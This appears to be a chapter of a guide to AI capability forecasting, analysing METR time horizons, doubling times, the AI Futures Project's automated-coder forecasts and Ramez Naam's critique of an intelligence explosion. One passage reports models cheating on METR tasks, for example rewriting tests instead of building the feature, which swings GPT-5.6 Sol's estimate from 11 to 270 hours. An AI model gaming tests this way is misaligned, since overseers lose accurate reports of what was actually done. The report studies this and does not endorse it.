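In January, METR (2026) published revised estimates based on 228 tasks instead of the earlier 170. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
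| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes to 293, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

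The speed of this growth depends on where the trend line starts. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days; since 2023, every 131 days; and since 2024, every 89 days. METR calculated these rates before the March correction, which makes the recent rise a little less steep. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The ECI's pace of 14 points a year also implies a little over four months, if five points still correspond to one doubling. But that conversion was based on METR's horizons, so the ECI figure is not independent support.

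People still cite the oldest figure, a doubling time of seven months, as if it were current. One example is *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how quickly developers adopted coding agents.

METR's choice of tasks also affects the rate. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set of tasks and 131 days on the new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same.

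The human timings seem to matter less for the rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for people who had failed a task and for tasks that nobody had timed, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less stable, since every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short if METR's timings were all wrong by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's. The doubling time could also change if METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

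### From twelve hours to a working month

A common milestone is the working month, about 167 hours. If growth continues at a constant rate, the time until agents can do half of such tasks is

time = doubling time × log2(target / present)

Opus 4.6 is a reasonable starting point because its 12-hour horizon is within the range that METR's tasks could measure. The target is 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double log2(13.9), or about 3.8, times. Counting from February 2026, when Anthropic released the model, that would take about 11 months at 89 days per doubling, 15 months at four months per doubling, and two years at 196 days per doubling.

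A manager who wants the agent to succeed four times out of five has to start from a shorter time horizon. The best 80% horizon METR measured on these tasks, from spring 2026, was about 3.1 hours. Getting from there to 167 hours takes 5.75 doublings, or 23 months at four months per doubling.

| Starting point | 89 days per doubling | 4 months | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% (February 2026) | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
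| 3.1 hours at 80% (April 2026) | September 2027 | March 2028 | May 2029 |

All six dates come from the same formula and METR's measurements, yet they differ by up to 28 months. Errors in the human timings could move them further. If every horizon were too long or too short by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the dates in the middle column would move by about five months.

How METR scores cheating can matter even more. In June, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to about 270, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as successes can only raise the estimate, so the lower figure must come from the stricter scoring. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress if each doubling takes four months. The higher figure implies that the model could already handle tasks that take a person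 a working month, while the lower one puts it no higher than Opus 4.6.

METR did not consider these estimates robust. The stricter scoring, which counts cheating as failure, is more useful to someone who wants an invoice button, because an agent that rewrites the test has not built the button. But it may understate a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

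### The case for using the trend

The argument for planning by the trend goes roughly as follows:

1. Many decisions take effect long after the measurements behind them.
2. The time horizon has grown exponentially for years.
3. It will probably keep growing in this way for as long as the plan has to last.
4. Longer horizons on test tasks mean that agents can do longer tasks at work.
5. People should therefore plan for the level that the trend points to.

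People who argue this way often leave the fourth premise unstated, and it is the weakest of the four.

Some decisions based on what tools can do now soon go out of date. Robbes and colleagues looked for traces of coding agents in 129,134 GitHub projects and estimated that between 16% and 23% had adopted one by the end of October 2025. Almost all the major AI companies had launched their agents only that spring. A firm that wrote its review rules for autocomplete in early 2025 could have found them out of date by the autumn.

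Testing also adds a delay. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and it doesn't test every model. In August 2026, its list still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. But some decisions, such as whether to merge a pull request today, depend on what the current agent can do, no matter how fast agents are improving.

### How steady the trend is

METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR also reports no sign of growth slowing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, extends the measurements. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

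The November update also responds to a serious weakness in the earlier estimates. Of the 228 tasks METR used in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. The top of the curve, where the fast growth of 2026 appears, therefore depended on very few timed tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR has now added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. This lets the test measure longer tasks, but the estimated times can still be wrong.

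*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that extra length hardly made tasks harder between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

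GPT-4 started near the bottom of that easy stretch, and the best models had passed it by early 2025, so crossing it may explain some of the rapid growth since 2023. But Fithian found that difficulty rose fairly evenly beyond 30 minutes, and growth there has also been fast. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose about twelvefold in just under a year, doubling roughly every 97 days. That rate is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from two imprecise estimates, but it does not depend on the easy stretch.

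### Whether it will continue

A trend that has held for seven years deserves some trust, but it is stronger evidence that growth is exponential than that growth follows any particular rate, such as doubling every 196 days or every 89 days.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an online post from early 2026, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training rewards success.) A company can easily increase this spending tenfold while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

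Growth could also speed up if AI helps develop AI. The Indian Express reports that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration as of October 2026. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

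Trend-based forecasts can also be too cautious. One group of researchers measured time horizons for models that had to answer without a written chain of thought. They used data from 2019 to April 2026, and their median forecast was that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 they tested GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks, but even the bottom of its full range, eight minutes, exceeds the forecast for 2028.

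Together, these cases are a reason to distrust any single rate. They don't show which way the next error will go.

### From test tasks to real work

A steady trend is not enough to support the fourth premise, because METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. They are self-contained and clearly specified, while an engineer at the billing company has to find out what the customer meant, which rule applies and whom to ask. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It also found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed such tests.

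METR defends the trend by arguing that the growth rate may carry over to other fields even if the level of ability does not. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth from very different levels, though the data for many of these benchmarks was weaker than for software. If agents can do two-hour tasks in one field and two-minute tasks in another, and both figures double every four months, the second field is about two years behind.

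The areas in that study still had benchmarks, however. This matters because reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to show, according to Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review. METR's November update included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that AI will replace engineers, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

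Deciding whether the invoice button should exist is more like designing a useful test than passing one. Hong's results support this distinction, since none of the six models she tested met Epoch's standard for its own staff, including the two with the highest ECI scores. On a task with a clear score, however, newer models do help people more, as METR found in its pilot with Fable 5.

### What happened inside OpenAI and Google

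Naam's main objection is that horizons are much shorter on real work at AI companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for vague instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores would be 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

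The gap is real, but part of it comes from how the two sides measure time. METR times people who are new to the project. Naam notes that an expert in the field could be as much as ten times faster, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take one of METR's testers up to 160. A full tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. The longer figure in Naam's comparison is also a projection. It comes to almost nine hours (33 times 16 minutes), while he gives four hours as the 80% horizon on METR's chart for Mythos Preview.

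OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures that help separate the level from the trend. From March to October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Two points are enough to fit METR's curve, so each month's pair of results gives a rough horizon. The table uses the geometric midpoint of each band, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, as the length of every task in it.

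| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

At a 50% success rate, agents doing real research at OpenAI improved almost as fast as the benchmark trend would predict, though from a much lower level. At 80%, they hardly improved at all, and Naam finds that their time horizon grew far more slowly than a projection of METR's chart would predict. On this evidence, enthusiasts and critics can both be right about OpenAI's agents over these seven months, depending on how reliable they want the agents to be.

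These horizons are rough, especially at 80%, because only the 50% horizon for October falls within the two bands, and the other three are extrapolated from the curve. If the pattern is real, agents may have become better at long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones. A vague request or a missing password can ruin a ten-minute job as easily as a four-hour one, and a better model may not help with either problem. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved. METR gives every model the same tasks, but a company's own tasks change, and harder ones would hide some of the progress.

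The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents at OpenAI succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single horizon for "research" averages over these differences, and one for "software engineering" would have the same problem.

Starting the projection from real work also delays the date when AI could complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. Going from 16 minutes at 80% success in October 2026 to 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the projected date is late 2029 instead of March 2028. At the table's 18 months per doubling, it would take about 14 years. The 14-year estimate isn't credible because it extends one rough estimate from seven months of data, but the 2028 date relies on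 an assumption about real work that these figures don't support.

### Half the time, and at what price

Gary Marcus has criticised METR's use of a 50% success rate. This is a strong objection, since few firms would keep an engineer whose work failed half the time. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that one broken task could distort the result. It also says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates on its tests, so it expects similar growth at higher success rates.

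On the earlier illustrative curve, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about eight minutes at 99%. If both horizons grow at the same rate, requiring 99% success only delays the date when agents can handle tasks of a given length. The OpenAI figures are a reason to doubt that both grow at the same rate in real work.

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes a developer eight hours by hand, and she needs half an hour to instruct the agent and check its work. An agent that succeeds half the time brings her average down to four and a half hours. If those steps take four hours instead, she saves nothing. The 50% horizon is therefore a fair guide for work that is easy to check, but a poor one for payment code, where a mistake may go unnoticed.

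Another objection is that the units are arbitrary. If minutes measured ability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (about 720) would be a bigger advance than everything in computing up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. The time people need rises steeply with difficulty, so steady progress in ability could produce exponential growth in the time horizon. This is a good reason not to call a model with twice the horizon twice as capable. But it does little to weaken the projection, which only estimates when agents will complete tasks of a certain length, not how intelligent they will be.

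The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that an agent may be able to do a month's work and still be too expensive to use for it. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Agents may still be worth the price to OpenAI. When it asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But a billing company's work may be worth less per hour than OpenAI's research, so even after agents can do tasks of a given length in tests, the company may not use them for such tasks until later, if at all.

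In the same figures, the median researcher's usage rose 62% from September to October. Another year at that monthly rate would bring it to about $780,000 a day. A month of growth is no basis for a year's forecast, and someone who rejects that projection should be equally wary of one that extends a year of fast growth in time horizons to 2030.

### Combining the level and the trend

Decisions that take effect now should be based on present ability. The longer the delay before a decision takes effect, the more weight the projected trend deserves, and the wider the range of outcomes the plan should cover.

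The best starting point for a projection is a firm's own record of what its agent can do. Suppose the billing company finds from its records that its agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take its engineers half an hour. The table projects this half-hour horizon at two rates, the 18 months implied by the OpenAI figures and the four months of the benchmark trend.

| Decision | Takes effect | Slow growth | Fast growth |
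|---|---|---|---|
| Merge an agent's pull request | Now | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Renew a contractor | In 6 months | 38 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| Train new engineers | In 2 years | 1 hour 16 minutes | 32 hours |
| Replace the billing system | In 3 years | 2 hours | 256 hours |

The trend is irrelevant to the pull request. For the contractor, even the fast projection is less than three times the present level, so the firm's records are still the best guide, with a small allowance for progress. After two years, today's half-hour would be a bad forecast at either rate, so the trend has to count for more. But the two projections differ by a factor of 25 by then, so a plan that depends on one of them being right is risky. The true figure could also fall outside their range, since growth could stop or become faster than the benchmark trend.

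The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies a similar test to plans for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thinks it could arrive in 2027, and considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than that. He also rejects plans that fail if progress takes longer, because small changes in an exponential can move the dates a lot.

The manager can use this test without accepting his timeline. If she trains the new engineers mainly to write routine code, the programme is worthwhile only if agents improve slowly. If she cancels it because agents will soon do everything, the firm may have nobody to review the billing code in 2028. Training people to specify features, check agents' work and understand the security rules is useful whether agents improve slowly or quickly. She can also test the newest agent on the same set of tasks every six months, and decide on the second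 year of the programme after two more measurements.

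## How to judge an analysis, with two worked examples

The manager can test an agent on her own tasks, but for most other questions about AI she has to rely on other people's analyses. She can catch most of the mistakes in them by asking seven questions.

| Question | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Which of the five claims is it about: ability, use, speed, output or jobs? | Treating evidence for one claim as proof of another |
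| Who measured it, and what do they gain if people believe it? | Mistaking an advertisement or a campaign for a measurement |
| Which model, on what date, with what set-up? | Applying an old or weak test to today's tools |
| What is the comparison? | Crediting AI with a difference that has another cause |
| How wide is the interval? | Reading a rough estimate as an exact one |
| Does the conclusion rest on the level or the trend? | Ruling out the future because of the present, or treating a projection as if it had come true |
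| What result would change the author's mind? | Defending a belief that no evidence could disturb |

Readers should ask the same questions of every analysis, whether or not they like it. calebp accused Fodor of failing to do this. The two analyses below reach very different conclusions about how fast AI will change. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over coding at the leading AI companies within a few years. Ramez Naam doubts that AI will soon improve itself to a level humans can't match.

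### What an automated coder is

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding by about the start of 2027. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. They define it as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

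This claim is about ability, although it sounds like one about jobs. An accounting firm would probably rather lose all its junior clerks than all its computers, but it keeps both. An AI company could reach this milestone without laying anyone off, and a billing company with an old codebase might reach it years after the AI company does.

OpenAI asked researchers a similar question about how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep coding agents. If OpenAI asked only about software engineers, and about giving them up permanently, an answer of 100% would mean that the automated coder had arrived.

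The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI models, but it advocates regulation, and early forecast dates make its case more urgent. According to its listings, in August 2026 the group published proposals for regulating AI, and in September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee.

### How the April dates moved

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Each thought the automated coder was about as likely to arrive before his date as after it. Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032.

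They relied mainly on METR's time horizon. METR had changed its set of tasks and tested new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and the horizon was growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need, from three years to one. This was a judgement he made because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much, whereas the faster doubling time came from measurements. The change removes log2(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At four months each, that brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total change in his forecast.

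Even the new line doesn't fully explain his date. The best 80% horizon METR measured that spring was 3.1 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from there takes 9.3 doublings. At four months each, that is just over three years, which puts the date in spring 2029. His median was almost a year earlier, so his forecast also seems to rely on growth speeding up. In August, the forecasters acknowledged that people disagree strongly about how much it will speed up, and that this can change the date enormously. They were also unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

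### Coding uplift

In August, the AI Futures Project added two more ways of estimating the date because of these problems. Each of the three methods starts from an "anchor", a quantity that people can track until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder. The anchors are the time horizon, coding uplift and revenue.

Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading AI companies. The forecasters give it the most weight. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the rest doubles at a steady rate:

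time = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo puts present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The table shows the results for other plausible numbers, counting from August 2026.

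| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | February 2029 |
| 2 | 20 months | 20 | September 2033 |

The present uplift of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The 32 is the median from the group's full model, and Kokotajlo thinks that figure is slightly too high.

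The two longer doubling times come from METR's (2026) survey of technical workers. Subtracting 1 from the respondents' value gains for March 2025, 2026 and 2027 gives 0.3, 1 and 1.5. The past rise, from 2025 to 2026, equals a doubling about every seven months, and the expected rise, from 2026 to 2027, equals a doubling about every 20 months. These figures measure value instead of coding speed, so they are no better suited to the forecast than Kokotajlo's five months, but they show how much the forecast depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

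Kokotajlo's estimate of a five-month doubling time also started from surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, which implies a doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

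The two surveys are not really comparable. The September respondents were among the heaviest users of Claude Code, and 1.25 was their median answer. The 4 was a geometric mean, which gives more weight to very high answers than a median does. If five people answer 1.5, 2, 2, 10 and 20, the median is 2 but the geometric mean is about 4.1. Some of the apparent rise may therefore come from surveying a different group and using a different kind of average.

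The forecasters reply that exaggeration would affect the doubling time only if it had grown. They are right that constant exaggeration would make no difference. If staff had claimed twice the true gain in both surveys, the true gain would still have grown twelvefold. But using a different average in each survey can have the same effect as growing exaggeration. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question framing.

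Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, citing METR's second trial. But 1.04 was the central estimate for the newly recruited developers, and METR's interval also included a slowdown. It is probably still a safe minimum, because METR thought the estimate was too low and the tools have improved since late 2025.

### Zero engineers times twenty

A reader raised a more basic problem in the comments. If AI multiplies the work of human engineers, then with no engineers the output is zero, however large the multiplier.

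Suppose AI makes coding at a company 20 times as fast, and the company has to give up either the AI or its engineers. Without AI, the engineers would produce a twentieth of the present output. An AI that can do every task, even clumsily, might easily produce more than that on its own, in which case the company would keep the AI and the automated coder would have arrived. But if AI can't do one essential task, such as deciding which customers may see an invoice, the company would have to keep its engineers, and the automated coder would not have arrived even though uplift is still 20.

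The group's full model allows some tasks to be much harder to automate than others. But asking engineers how much faster they work today is a poor way to find out how hard the last few tasks will be. Halstead similarly thinks AI's judgement, or its tendency to pursue something other than what people want, might hold it back even as its technical skill grows.

### Why three similar dates are weak support

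For the revenue anchor, the forecasters found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points its models gained in capability on the ECI. They extended this relationship and guessed how much revenue the leading company would have when it first built an automated coder.

Revenue is mainly evidence of use, and it can rise for reasons that have little to do with ability. For example, a company might shift some of its computers from research to serving customers. The forecasters acknowledge this and tried to allow for it when choosing their numbers. They expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

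All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo considers some reason for confidence. That would be a good reason if three groups had chosen the numbers independently, but the same three people chose them for every anchor, including the level that counts as an automated coder. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift figures. All three anchors also feed into the same model of growth in computing power and research, so a mistake in that model would affect every date.

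The forecasters are more careful about uncertainty than a single date suggests. Halstead's result from the model was a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He cut these to 60% and 80% to allow for factors the model might have missed. Quoting only "2028" leaves out that Halstead, one of the three forecasters, saw a 40% chance that it would not arrive by January 2030.

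The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Before then, the group had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for one, so the April and August dates may not be fully comparable. The assumption also makes the forecasts harder to test. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. If 2029 arrives without an automated coder, the forecasters and their critics could disagree about whether a slowdown or a flawed forecast was the reason. Estimating the delay from each pause when it happens would make that disagreement easier to settle.

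### Grading AI 2027

The group has also checked its own predictions. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the group estimated 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% as his working figure.

The scenario takes 1.75 years to get from April 2025 to an automated coder at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, the same progress would take 2.33 years, putting the automated coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. These dates assume that the rest of the scenario unfolds at the same relative speed as the beginning, although the later parts depend more on AI speeding up its own development.

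The AI Futures Project made many numerical predictions in advance and published how they turned out, which few people who write about AI do. By that standard, it does much better than Amodei's remark about 90% of code. But the forecasters graded themselves and chose which measures to include. In August, they dropped some predictions because they were old, so part of the rise from 65% may come from that.

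Uplift scored only 17% in February, which the average doesn't show. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score was low mainly because the group had changed its mind about how much AI was helping when the scenario began. METR's trial showing a slowdown had not yet come out when they wrote *AI 2027*. In another reply, the AI Futures Project forecasters wrote that they "really wish" they had better estimates of uplift. By August, they were giving uplift more weight than any other anchor.

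In November, they changed their forecasts again after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. As thezvi recounts, the forecasters calculated that AI's contribution to this speed was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had given the acceleration about a 4% chance. All three now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research as well as coding, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030.

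An earlier model had given December 2028 for a milestone slightly stronger than the automated coder. Lifland had overruled it and said 2030, and in August he was glad he had, because he still thought his date looked better. Three months later, he expected AI to be able to take over research itself by 2027. He was clearly willing to change his mind, but a three-year shift after one report also suggests that his earlier median was much less certain than it looked.

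### Fifteen minutes of real research

Naam is a futurist and science-fiction author. The blogger Noah Smith, who published his essay, says Naam predicted the growth of solar power and batteries early on. Naam argues in the September 2026 essay, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, that AI is already helping to improve itself but that this won't soon lead to a runaway rise in ability.

Naam distinguishes five kinds of self-improvement, ranging from AI making researchers more productive, through AI doing more of the work alone, to a runaway loop. People call all of these "recursive self-improvement", and Naam refers readers to a guide by Tom Cunningham for more meanings. His distinctions help avoid arguments in which one person means better tools and another means the end of human control.

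Naam's best evidence is OpenAI's record of how agents did on real research tasks. Even on tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, the agents finished without help only 86% of the time. He puts their 80% time horizon at roughly 15 minutes for January to July 2026, and says July was similar to the period as a whole.

This is better evidence about research at OpenAI than any benchmark. OpenAI collected it and would have liked a higher number, so it had little reason to make its agents look worse than they were. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and turns to evidence from inside the company.

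The comparison with July is less informative than it sounds. If the horizon had doubled every five months from January, July's figure would have been only about 45% above the seven-month average, or 22 minutes instead of 15. A difference that small would be easy to miss in rough data, especially if most of the tasks came from the later months.

OpenAI's figures for March to October support Naam's conclusion at 80% success but not at 50%, where the horizon more than doubled. He therefore has fairly good evidence that research agents were not becoming much more dependable, but it doesn't show that they had stopped improving.

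Naam compares the 15 minutes with two other horizons. Epoch AI's rule for converting ECI points into time horizons implies that GPT-5.6 Sol should have had an 80% horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long as the 15 minutes. *AI 2027* had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times as long as the 15 minutes. He concludes that people should be wary of calling the scenario "on track".

These ratios mix the question of whether benchmark tasks are easier than real research, which they clearly are, with the question of whether *AI 2027* was right about progress on benchmarks. Naam uses the same ECI rule to calculate that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, should have reached 11 hours. On that measure, the scenario was only about two months early. Although the 11 hours is projected rather than measured, it allows a comparison with the kind of task the forecast was about. Naam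 warns that his own comparison is not like for like.

### No tasks done alone

Naam also uses Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's AI research by how much of it Claude does. In Anthropic's chart, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks. Naam finds this impressive but points out that Claude completed none of them entirely by itself.

That is true of the level, but the trend is different. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, still under human supervision. In February, someone could have argued that Claude would not lead research soon because it led almost none. By August, that argument would have looked weak.

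The evidence for the rise is no stronger than other evidence from companies with something to sell. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and it benefits if customers and investors believe that Claude can do research. The zero is evidence that people were still necessary in August, but not that they will still be necessary in 2028.

### A loop five to ten times too weak

Naam's boldest claim is that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. We can think of the loop's strength as how much further improvement each improvement in AI makes possible.

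Suppose researchers improve their AI by 10 points on some scale, and the better AI then helps them find another 5 points, then 2.5, and so on. Each gain is half the one before, so the loop has a strength of 0.5, and the extra gains add up to 10 points. At a strength of 1, the loop sustains itself because the gains stay the same size, and above 1 they keep growing. In this simple model, Naam's claim implies a present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 10-point improvement would lead to only 1.1 to 2.5 extra points.

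A gap of five to ten times might still close quickly. If the loop's strength doubled every six months, a rate nobody has measured, it would reach 1 in 14 to 20 months. Whether it can grow that fast depends on why the loop is weak. If it is weak mainly because people still do much of the research, it will become stronger as AI takes over their work. Giving AI more of the work will help much less if the main reason is that good ideas are getting harder to find.

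Naam favours the second explanation. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he is reported as arguing that each increase in AI ability produces a smaller speedup in research, and that further progress takes exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

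Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an AI that could handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the result. The paper concludes the opposite, that software progress probably outpaces growth in research effort. If so, the loop's strength could exceed 1 once AI did all the research. Both sides must estimate how hard ideas will be to find in a situation that has never existed, so a confident answer either way would go well beyond the evidence.

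### Has progress already sped up?

Noahpinion also lists Naam's argument that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. That claim was already too strong in September, because in April Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, which it attributed to models that reason before they answer. Such an acceleration could come from a better training method, without AI doing any research, so it doesn't refute Naam's view of the loop.

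METR's November report is more relevant. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and saw test scores for three models more capable than any the public had used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change, but that this explanation no longer works once the internal models are included.

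METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised its pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates the AI Futures Project had used, had expected AI to raise the pace to only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam's reading of the public evidence in September was defensible, but anyone repeating it in December has to address METR's findings.

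The report has its own weakness on the question of who benefits. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it decided what to redact. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take METR's judgement on trust.

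A company that moves twice as fast also doesn't necessarily have a self-sustaining loop. A new generation of tools might double its pace once without leading to further speedups.

### The two analyses by the same standard

| Question | AI Futures Project | Naam |
|---|---|---|
| Which claim? | Pass: a precise definition, though easy to mistake for a forecast about jobs | Pass: separates better tools from a runaway loop |
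| Who measured it? | Partial: relies on Anthropic's staff rating their own speed | Pass: uses company records that don't flatter the company |
| Model, date, set-up? | Partial: gives dates but combines surveys of different groups | Partial: gives dates but pools seven months of changing models |
| Comparison? | Fail: compares a median with a geometric mean | Fail: compares a benchmark forecast with real research |
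| Interval? | Pass: gives chances for several dates | Partial: gives a wide range for the loop but treats a rough horizon as flat |
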